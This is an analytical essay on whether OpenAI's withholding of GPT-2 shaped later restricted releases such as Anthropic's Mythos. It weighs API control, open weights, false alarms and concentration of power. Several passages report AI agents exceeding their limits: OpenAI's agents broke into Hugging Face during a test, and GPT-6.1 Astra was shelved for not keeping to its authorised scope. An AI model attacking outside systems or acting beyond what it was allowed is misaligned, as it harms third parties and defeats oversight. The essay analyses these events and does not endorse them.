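In early 2020, the largest companies were also withholding models. Google held back its chatbot, Microsoft the weights of a 17-billion-parameter language model, and Facebook a poker program that could have helped people cheat online. Cameron, an OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that Microsoft had acted out of concern about text generation, but he was describing another company's motives and had reason to want his own policy to look influential. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers on these projects.

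Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, later said that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google did not release some of its language models. She said her managers were genuinely worried about misuse. Her account supports the view that Google feared harm, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was the reason.

The link from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is easier to trace, because OpenAI built both. In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply, but never held its weights. OpenAI could scan what went in and out, inspect products before approving them, cut off abusers, or withdraw the model. It discovered, for instance, that people were using a storytelling product to write sexual stories about children, which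 it could not have seen if the product had run on a downloaded copy of the model.

In 2019, OpenAI had annoyed academics by trusting only a few partner groups with the larger versions of GPT-2. The API also solved this problem, because OpenAI could let many researchers study GPT-3 without giving any of them a copy. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that he saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". This is the clearest testimony that the handling of a weak model affected the handling of the next one.

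A company interested only in profit would have chosen much the same arrangement. The API started as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, who soon realised that it might make a product, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company the year before. Some of OpenAI's other precautions are harder to explain by profit. Cameron said OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and made it "a really big, dull paper" to avoid exciting competitors. Public interest jumped anyway in July 2020, after API customers started posting examples of GPT-3 writing software.

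The API controlled who had the model much better than staged release did. In February 2022, nearly two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an equivalent. The main reason was cost. GPT-3 had taken more than a hundred times as much computing as GPT-2, and Leahy, who had trained his copy of GPT-2 alone, said he could not have built GPT-3 by himself. His group, EleutherAI, wanted to publish a full-sized copy and made a deal to use processors from CoreWeave, a cloud company, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed the order. By February 2022, EleutherAI had released a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

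The cost of training had reduced the number of groups able to release such a model (*n* in the earlier table). A norm is much easier to keep among four companies than among fifty laboratories, but the number of groups rises again as computing gets cheaper. In May 2022 Meta began sharing a GPT-3-sized model with outside researchers, and BigScience, an international collaboration, published another soon afterwards. Both said they did this partly because other companies kept their models closed. OpenAI's restrictions had therefore helped to inspire a movement towards more open release.

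The norm that did form among the leading laboratories also had a large gap, because they stopped giving away weights but mostly kept describing how they had trained their models. EleutherAI copied its training settings from the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to search for its own. Such details are probably more useful than an old model's weights to somebody trying to build a stronger system. Withholding weights helps prevent misuse of a finished model, but Shlegeris was more worried about laboratories racing to build dangerous systems and rushing them out.

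Shevlane thinks this gap has a structural cause. People who want to make AI safer start with what they can control, such as release timing or the list of approved customers, and then focus on the risks those controls can reduce. The slow build-up of published methods across the field may be the most dangerous part of AI research, and nobody could control it. He concluded that neither staged release nor the API could cope with a system that threatened human survival. If he is right, a laboratory can follow the GPT-2 precedent perfectly and still do little about the risk that was supposed to justify that precedent.

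### The restricted models of 2026

In 2019 Chip Huyen, an Nvidia engineer, thought staged release would not work for GPT-2 because the model was too easy to copy, but she said it might still be useful as "a precedent for future projects". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes her remark and argues that an unexpected precedent emerged. Companies tested their models before release, added safeguards, and published reports on the results, while staged release did not catch on.

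In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws first. OpenAI was planning a similarly limited release for a cybersecurity product.

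In September OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), while it released the rest of the model more widely. Later that month it shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

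Some of the same people were involved in 2019 and 2026. Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, was OpenAI's research director when it withheld GPT-2, and Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* reports that he insisted the world needed time to prepare. Jack Clark, who had explained the GPT-2 decision to the public and to Congress, also co-founded Anthropic. The GPT-2 decision could have set a precedent that they carried from OpenAI to Anthropic.

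The same beliefs could also explain the caution in both 2019 and 2026. People who favoured caution in 2019 would probably have favoured it in 2026 even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 on the first day. The precedent matters only if withholding GPT-2 itself changed something, perhaps by teaching them how to restrict a model or by making restriction respectable to investors and colleagues.

Two developments in 2026 count against a strong norm. First, in February, Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A written promise from a company known for caution is a much stronger precedent than a nine-month experiment with GPT-2, yet Anthropic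 dropped it under competitive pressure.

A reasonable defence of Anthropic's change is that a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. But a norm is meant to solve this problem by giving each company reason to expect that the others will pause too. If a company drops its promise because it doubts its rivals, it gives them a reason to doubt it as well.

Two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos, so it had not abandoned caution altogether. Restricting a release costs a company less than pausing development, because it loses only some sales of the current model and can keep working on the next one. The whole industry may come to delay releases in this way while continuing to develop new models.

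The second development is that other companies still publish strong models for anyone to download. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that it scored 46.3 on a broad index of ability. The leading closed model scored 58 that month, which suggests that few developers have the most capable systems. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, guessed in April that only three to five companies would be able to build something like Mythos in the following months. But developers outside the United States do not have to follow a custom that American companies share, and one of them could publish an equivalent model as soon as it has one.

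### Did the 2019 case cause any of this?

Anthropic had an obvious reason to withhold Mythos in 2026, and might have done so even if it had never heard of GPT-2. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Romero contrasts Anthropic, which knew what people might do with its model, with OpenAI, which withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it did not know.

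Any company that sells access to a model has a financial reason to keep the weights secret. Profit is a weaker explanation for refusing to sell access to most customers, and Romero takes the lost revenue as a sign that Anthropic was sincere. Big Technology is less sure, and asks whether calling a model "most dangerous" has become a way to advertise it as the most powerful, and whether Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. If it did, turning customers away would have lost it little revenue.

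Crootof foresaw the suspicion that companies would use safety as a pretext. She answered that a developer can keep a model private but still be open about what the model can do and why it is being withheld, so that outsiders can judge the reasons. The withholding of Mythos met this standard better than that of GPT-2, because Anthropic's partners and the British government could check the company's claims about hacking for themselves. That makes it more likely that the danger was real, but it cannot show whether danger was Anthropic's only reason for withholding the model.

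Government pressure probably came too late to explain the original decision. Big Technology reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned banks about Mythos after Anthropic announced the restrictions. But Anthropic may have expected officials to react, and it may also have feared lawsuits if criminals used its model to break into a hospital.

The precedent's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would restrict a plainly dangerous model 90% of the time with the GPT-2 precedent and 85% of the time without it. The precedent then accounts for 5 of every 90 restrictions, or about 6%. For a model whose danger is unclear, the figures might be 40% and 20%, so the precedent would account for half of the restrictions.

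On this reasoning, Mythos is a poor test of GPT-2's influence, because its danger was too obvious. A precedent should matter most for borderline models, which attract less news coverage. Decisions about them could still be important, since the first system able to cause a catastrophe may not look dangerous to the people who built it.

Better evidence could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it |
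|---|---|
| The 2019 precedent | Internal notes that cite GPT-2 before a decision; more restraint at companies that hired its staff than at equally capable rivals |
| Profit | Companies lift restrictions when a rival releases a similar model or when they get more chips |
| Liability | Restrictions tighten after court rulings and vary with the law in each country |
| Government pressure | Restrictions follow requests from officials |
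| Plain danger | Companies with no connection to GPT-2 restrict the same abilities and release the rest |

OpenAI's treatment of Astra partly fits the last row, because OpenAI restricted the model's hacking abilities and released its other abilities. But OpenAI also withheld GPT-2, so its behaviour cannot rule out the first row. A better test would be whether a developer with no former OpenAI or Anthropic staff also withholds a model as capable as Mythos. If it does, the GPT-2 precedent was probably not necessary for that decision.

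Interviews like Shevlane's would help, but notes written at the time would be more reliable because people tend to remember flattering reasons for what they did. Investigators would also have to account for ideas that were already spreading before GPT-2. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shlegeris worked, had decided in 2018, without OpenAI's example, to stop publishing most of its research by default.

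There is decent evidence that in 2019 and 2020 GPT-2 changed how some developers behaved when caution required little sacrifice. There is weaker evidence that it influenced how OpenAI released GPT-3, and almost none that it was needed for the restrictions of 2026.

### Precedents from computer security and biology

OpenAI cited computer security and biotechnology as fields to learn from. In computer security, people who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker in private, wait for an agreed period, often 90 days, and then publish the details. This gives the maker time to fix it, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the problem.

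Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that disclosure practices for software flaws carry over to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Whether that is true of other knowledge depends on whether attackers would have found it anyway, how easily they can use it, and whether defenders can turn it into a remedy that spreads quickly. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody could send one to the readers who might believe GPT-2's articles or the regulators who might receive its fake comments. Defenders may therefore be able to do much less than attackers with a published text generator.

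The comparison suits Mythos better, because its most alarming outputs are the software flaws it finds, and Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start is close to what security researchers have long done. That older and more successful practice is another reason to doubt that Anthropic based its decision on GPT-2. The fit is still imperfect, because the model can keep finding new flaws after the known ones are repaired, so there is no date on which it becomes safe to publish the weights. Many hospitals and small firms also install repairs late or never.

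Biologists were cautious when they first began joining DNA from different organisms, and later relaxed. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments of this kind because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its apparent risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines based on this approach in 1976. It began loosening them at the end of the decade, as experiments went on without the feared accidents, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed little special permission.

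Asilomar shows that early caution doesn't have to set a permanent precedent. The scientists could relax their rules because they had tied them to a risk they could study. AI companies may find it harder to do the same. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and many of those depended on the National Institutes of Health for money, so the agency could make caution a condition of its grants. Commercial biotechnology had also barely begun. AI companies in 2026 have very large sales to protect and many sources of money, so no single funder can make them wait.

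The 1975 Asilomar conference influenced how scientists handled a more powerful technology forty years later. In 2015 two of its organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, joined other researchers in urging scientists not to edit the genes of human embryos in order to produce children. Asilomar was well known, and most scientists heeded the warning. But in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but this came too late to prevent the edits.

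## What does it cost to treat a weak model as dangerous?

Withholding a nearly harmless model prevents almost no direct harm, so any downsides must be weighed against the value of the precedent. The worked example in which a precedent prevented 60,000 expected deaths left these downsides out. Critics say that people may stop believing warnings about AI, and that rivals may copy the model in protest. Researchers also lose something to study, a few companies may gain power, and the public may worry about the wrong things. Some of these downsides would weaken the precedent itself, because a custom of caution depends on people believing those who call for it.

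### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the news "primarily a public-relations story". In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he described it as part of a campaign that OpenAI had begun with GPT-2. He said that on the surface the company warns that its technology is dangerous, but it also wants people to conclude that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments and a privileged position with regulators. Some people had already suggested in 2019 that OpenAI was trying to create hype by exaggerating GPT-2's power, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language*.

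Thickstun may be right about OpenAI's motives, but the break-in did happen. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did, and a victim has little reason to invent an attack that makes another company look powerful. Thickstun agreed that language models are getting good at finding security flaws. He also made a serious argument about security that doesn't depend on GPT-2's history. He expects these models to help defenders at least as much as attackers, provided that both have comparable ones, because a model costs less than a human expert.

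Other experts saw a real failure. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet for the test but was running them without the filters that normally stop them from attacking. Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, rejected the claim that the agents had simply followed instructions, telling Scientific American that an attack on an outside firm was plainly out of bounds. OpenAI also said that it had added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School inferred that the company had lacked such monitoring before, which would be an odd thing to reveal if the aim were to impress investors.

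Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October 2026, answers the broader charge that AI companies issue warnings to sell their products. Dario Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence ten months before he started the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. These cases are good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are accurate, since OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried about GPT-2 too.

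Journalists brought up GPT-2 again when Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, but several took the new warning seriously. *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;*, an article on the Greek news site LiFO, recalled that companies had built much stronger systems since 2019 without causing Armageddon, and noted that Anthropic had run the tests itself and would profit from seeming to have the cleverest model. But it concluded that Amodei might be right this time, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined Anthropic's programme for repairing flaws. Mint also began with GPT-2, then told readers not to dismiss Amodei's warnings. After seven years, Romero was still unsure whether OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 had been a marketing gimmick, though he leaned towards thinking it was genuine.

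Anthropic had evidence that a sceptic could check. The Decoder reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times and missed. On a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Outsiders had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that security reports written with AI had been laughably bad until "the world switched" about a month earlier.

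A false alarm should still lower trust somewhat, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous. A careful company and a careless one both warn about 90% of dangerous models, but the careful company also warns about 10% of safe ones and the careless company about 60%. Listeners don't know which kind they are dealing with and start by thinking the two equally likely. If *f* is the rate of false alarms they expect from the company, the chance that a warning is true is

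(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*).

Each false alarm makes it more likely that the company is careless, which raises *f*.

| False alarms so far | Expected rate *f* | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 22% |
| One | 53% | 16% |
| Two | 59% | 15% |

A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than this chance multiplied by the loss it would prevent. The loss must be at least 4.5 times the cost of the precaution before any false alarm, and about 6.3 times after one. The loss from missing a true warning about Mythos could easily be larger than that, since repairing the OpenBSD flaw cost little compared with leaving every machine that had it open to attack. In this model, trust never falls below 14%, because even the careless company warns about dangerous models more often than about safe ones.

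Real people may stop listening to warnings altogether. Nobody appears to have measured whether GPT-2 made anyone trust later warnings less. A researcher could test this by reminding half a group of readers about GPT-2, then showing the whole group a new warning.

### What did OpenAI say, and what did people hear?

OpenAI was criticized partly for a claim it had not made, that it was sure GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Its announcement cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called its decision an experiment. Even the fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, which argued for release, noted that the company did not claim to be confident. But the headline of an article by the journalist Dan Robitzski (2019), *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous*, had already presented this uncertainty as belief. Another headline that month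 told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought GPT-2's text was astoundingly humanlike, but she still called the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought.

OpenAI later said it had meant to tell journalists that it wasn't completely sure GPT-2 was safe, not that it knew the model was dangerous. Its representatives said they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2, according to The Next Web. This clarification has mostly been forgotten. In 2026 Mint, The Decoder and Hindustan Times all wrote that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Hindustan Times traced a habit of "emphasising apocalyptic danger" back to that declaration, although the dangers OpenAI had listed were fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

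OpenAI was partly to blame, because it had sent selected journalists an email about both the new model and the ethics of releasing such models. The Next Web argued that combining the two invited confusion. OpenAI could not control reporters' appetite for drama, which had not faded by 2026. The computer scientist Cal Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* collected examples from coverage of the Hugging Face incident, including the Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and an Associated Press joke about the director of *The Terminator*. A developer that withholds a model can therefore expect the public to hear a stronger warning than the one it gave.

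Shlegeris's version of the argument partly avoids this problem. Someone who says from the start that a model is nearly harmless, and that withholding it is practice for later, has not raised a false alarm and should not make people distrust later warnings. The drawback is that withholding a model as practice attracts less attention, and Zelikman hoped that the attention around GPT-2 would lead to laws.

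### Did withholding GPT-2 provoke the copies?

Clark thinks OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2 partly backfired. He says some people saw the staged release as weird marketing for a trinket, and others as an insult to academic custom and to the word "open" in the company's name. He suspects this drove people to build similar models to "prove us wrong", and gives Salesforce's model, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as examples. He believes fewer groups would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it.

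Leahy's story fits this, since the mystery around GPT-2 made copying it more attractive to him. Other groups fit less well, because people who wanted to rebuke OpenAI for withholding a model would be unlikely to withhold their own. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that some of the five groups that had replicated the full model by August 2019 also chose a staged release. Grover's developers held back their largest model for months.

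Even if Clark is right, fewer replications would not have meant fewer people with a copy. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February, few people would have bothered to build their own, but anyone could have downloaded it. The lasting harm of a replication is that it teaches people how to train such models. Leahy learned to do this by copying GPT-2, and a year later he helped start a group that tried to copy GPT-3. That group would probably have found the skills elsewhere, so this harm from withholding GPT-2 seems real but small.

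Clark worries more about laws. Looking back in 2024, he wrote that people in AI have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. He called this "a big problem" when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy. He had come to doubt proposals to license AI developers, make large open models harder to release, or pause AI development worldwide. He argued that governments seldom give power back, and pointed to the American nuclear regulator, which seems to have discouraged the building of reactors. He also thought that people who believe they are saving humanity tend to overlook how unpopular their ideas are, and so create opponents.

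These objections apply less to a company that delays its own model. OpenAI took no power from anyone by withholding GPT-2, and it reversed the decision within nine months. The objections are stronger against Zelikman's hope for legislation, because a law based on a mistaken forecast may stay in force after the forecast is proved wrong.

But poor timing can also mean acting too late. Britain's AISI underestimated how fast models' hacking ability was growing. Waiting until the danger is obvious depends on good timing as much as acting early does. Clark accepts part of this. He wrote that strong regulation may become necessary if AI keeps improving as his colleagues expect, but he doubted that anyone had calculated how much freedom would be lost if they were right, or how many opportunities would be lost if they were wrong.

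He prefers a few policies that would be good in any future. The main one is for governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how widely they spread, which OpenAI had recommended in its GPT-2 announcement. This advice has held up better than the list of misuses. For example, AISI's tests of Mythos gave the public a source other than Anthropic for judging how dangerous the model was. Monitoring cannot stop a dangerous model, but it makes both false alarms and missed dangers less likely.

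### What research does secrecy prevent?

Two years after Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, EleutherAI, a group he had co-founded, argued for publishing a much larger model. The group, then made up of volunteers using donated computers, wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It described AI safety as one of the most important problems and said that release would let people without much money do safety research. It believed that dangerously powerful systems might be larger versions of existing language models, and that researchers should therefore study the existing ones while they were still fairly harmless.

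This research needs a model's weights, the numbers inside it, because interpretability tries to work out how those numbers produce the model's answers. EleutherAI added that some abilities appear only in large models, so small ones are not always an adequate substitute.

Later research has supported the first point. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 small components that GPT-2 used to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They switched components off or replaced their outputs to see which affected the answer. An interface that only returned text wouldn't have allowed this. EleutherAI itself published Pythia in 2023, a set of models with snapshots from throughout their training, so that others could study how abilities develop. Kirk and colleagues also needed open weights to make a chatbot warmer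 or colder in their experiment on emotional dependence.

However, Wang and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the first day, so the staged release would not have delayed them. Other studies, such as the tests that found prejudice about dialect in GPT-4, didn't need weights, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's. Companies can also study their own models, although outsiders then have to trust what they report. Withholding a model therefore most hinders outside researchers who study the inner structure of large models, and GPT-2's nine months of partial secrecy delayed little of that work.

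EleutherAI's second claim was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published its paper. The paper showed that building such a model was simple in principle, so anyone with enough money could then do it. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of people to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought they could get such a model whatever others did. Withholding the weights would then prevent at most the harm caused by everyone else, which is under 1% by EleutherAI's estimate.

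Some of this was right. By mid-2021 EleutherAI could list six large models from other organisations, two of them Chinese, and OpenAI had estimated its own lead over imitators at about six months at best. But EleutherAI gave no data for the 99%, and later events make it look far too high. The group argued that if volunteers could build such a model, almost anyone could, yet by February 2022 its largest model was only a ninth the size of GPT-3.

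The propagandists and hackers of 2024 and 2025 also used models that others had built. CopyCop probably used weights that Meta had published, and the Russian state hackers suspected of running LAMEHUG used Alibaba's. Such hackers belong in the dangerous 1% if anyone does. By Musser's estimates, adapting a free model is far cheaper than training one. Publishing weights therefore gave a usable tool to people who, unlike rich laboratories, could not afford to build a model from the published paper.

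EleutherAI also said that if it had a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, it would not release it because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". OpenAI had given a very similar reason for withholding GPT-2, that it wasn't sure the model was safe. EleutherAI agreed that some models should be withheld, but disagreed with OpenAI about which ones.

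Rules based on model size have not worked well, because further training can make a small model more useful than a much larger one. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds instead depend on what a model can do. EleutherAI's policy makes more sense as a rule about ability, under which a developer publishes models whose limits it has measured and withholds models whose limits it cannot measure. That rule would have made GPT-2, but not Mythos, a candidate for early release.

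EleutherAI's remaining argument was that keeping models private is security theatre, because a company gives up almost nothing by selling access through an API and claiming credit for safety, while cheap human trolls go on deceiving people. The comparison with trolls was fair in 2021. But an API also lets a company see misuse and cut it off, and OpenAI has since used this to shut down dozens of networks that were misusing its models. This may offer less protection than OpenAI's publicity suggests, but it gives the company more control than anyone has over a downloaded copy.

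### Does caution give a few companies too much power?

OpenAI's critics in 2019 feared that other laboratories would follow its example. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that AI research was already concentrated in a few organizations because training a large model takes so much data and computing power. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their work secret, and the custom of publishing gave them a social reason to share it. If a respected laboratory broke the custom, others might decide that secrecy was acceptable, and open research could give way to "an arms race between corporate giants".

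Shlegeris and EFF both believed that the handling of GPT-2 would shape what other laboratories considered normal, which is the third step of the argument, but they disagreed about whether this was good. Anyone who argues that GPT-2 set a valuable precedent for withholding models has to accept that it could also have set one for concentrating them.

EFF was especially annoyed that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew had seen it. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also led research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while making its results impossible to reproduce. The Next Web paraphrased her as worrying less about fake news written by AI than about fake news about AI. OpenAI could have avoided some of these problems by giving a hundred universities the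 full model in February while keeping it from the public. This would have added little risk, since the program wrote passable news stories.

EFF also objected to OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, because OpenAI had no software maker to warn about a flaw and had announced no date for publishing GPT-2. EFF thought the risk would only grow as powerful institutions copied the model while the public knew little about it. The missing date also raised a concern about power, because secrecy meant to be temporary can easily become permanent if it has no end date.

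Much of what EFF feared has happened. The leading American companies sell access to their best models and keep the weights, and only a handful of companies can build anything comparable. But most of this would probably have happened without GPT-2, because training became so expensive and the models so profitable. Not every company followed OpenAI's example, either, and some, such as Xiaomi, publish strong models today.

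The worry about power remains even if a company is sincere. In 2015, before he had an AI company, Altman wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Astral Codex Ten cites this to show that he was not making up dangers to help his business. The quotation also shows that he wanted rules that would favour some developers over others, and someone who later runs an AI company is likely to count it among the good ones.

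Restricting access to a model can put smaller companies at a disadvantage, even when the model is truly dangerous, as Mythos is. Anthropic's eleven named partners were mostly very large companies, including Amazon, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and over 40 other organisations got access. A bank on the list could search its own software for flaws months before a smaller competitor. LiFO reports that once $100 million in free credits ran out, partners would pay five times as much for Mythos as for Anthropic's older Opus model. Thickstun's optimism about security depends on defenders having models as good as the attackers', and Anthropic chose which defenders would get Mythos.

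But people without access to Mythos benefit too. When developers repair a flaw in OpenBSD or FFmpeg, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that look after free software, and planned to let security professionals apply for access if its restrictions affected their work. The concentration of power is a stronger objection to withholding GPT-2, because withholding it protected people from very little.

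Before making models like Mythos widely available, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. This suggests that a developer can use a weaker model to prepare for a stronger one without withholding the weaker model from researchers and customers. The approach would not work in the same way for a model whose weights anyone could download, because users can remove the safeguards.

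### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" replied that the letter was helping to spread fear and hype. They thought people should look at what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and flooding the world with synthetic text. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose what their systems were trained on and hold them responsible for the results.

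An editorial in Nature that June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a similar case. It said that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race one another, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It said the image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while people whom AI already harms have little say.

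Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, covered its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants rated how much various risks worried them. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

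People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about extinction. The samples were large enough to make it unlikely that reading about catastrophe greatly distracts readers from immediate harms. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

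But people answering a survey can express as much concern as they like about every risk, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Headlines could push a law on discrimination off the agenda without reducing any reader's worries. Reading a few headlines once is also very different from reading years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not budgets or laws, where much of the damage would occur according to Gebru and Nature.

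GPT-2 offers some evidence of distraction, though of a more ordinary kind. OpenAI had hoped for a discussion about publishing research, but The Next Web reported that AI researchers argued about exaggerated headlines when they could have been discussing how to detect fake text. Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, was more positive, telling MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment" because the debate had revealed how many details matter in deciding what to publish. These accounts are compatible because The Next Web was describing the week after the announcement, while Eckersley was describing the following six months.

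People with very different aims have called the fear of catastrophe a distraction. Gebru and Bender, who called it that, wanted more regulation of AI companies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, used the same word in November 2026 and said such fears were no reason to regulate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, he thought that laboratories should shut down if their models proved unsafe, and that existing law would make them pay heavily for any damage. Nvidia sells the chips these laboratories use to train their models, so Huang has a financial interest in the question.

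At least one proposed bill illustrates the critics' worry about laws. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic, whose share-sale prospectus lists existential risk among the dangers, proposed an AI safety bill that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Such a bill could help against large disasters, and other laws could cover smaller harms. But if legislators passed only that bill, the parents of a teenager like Adam Raine would still have to rely on the courts.
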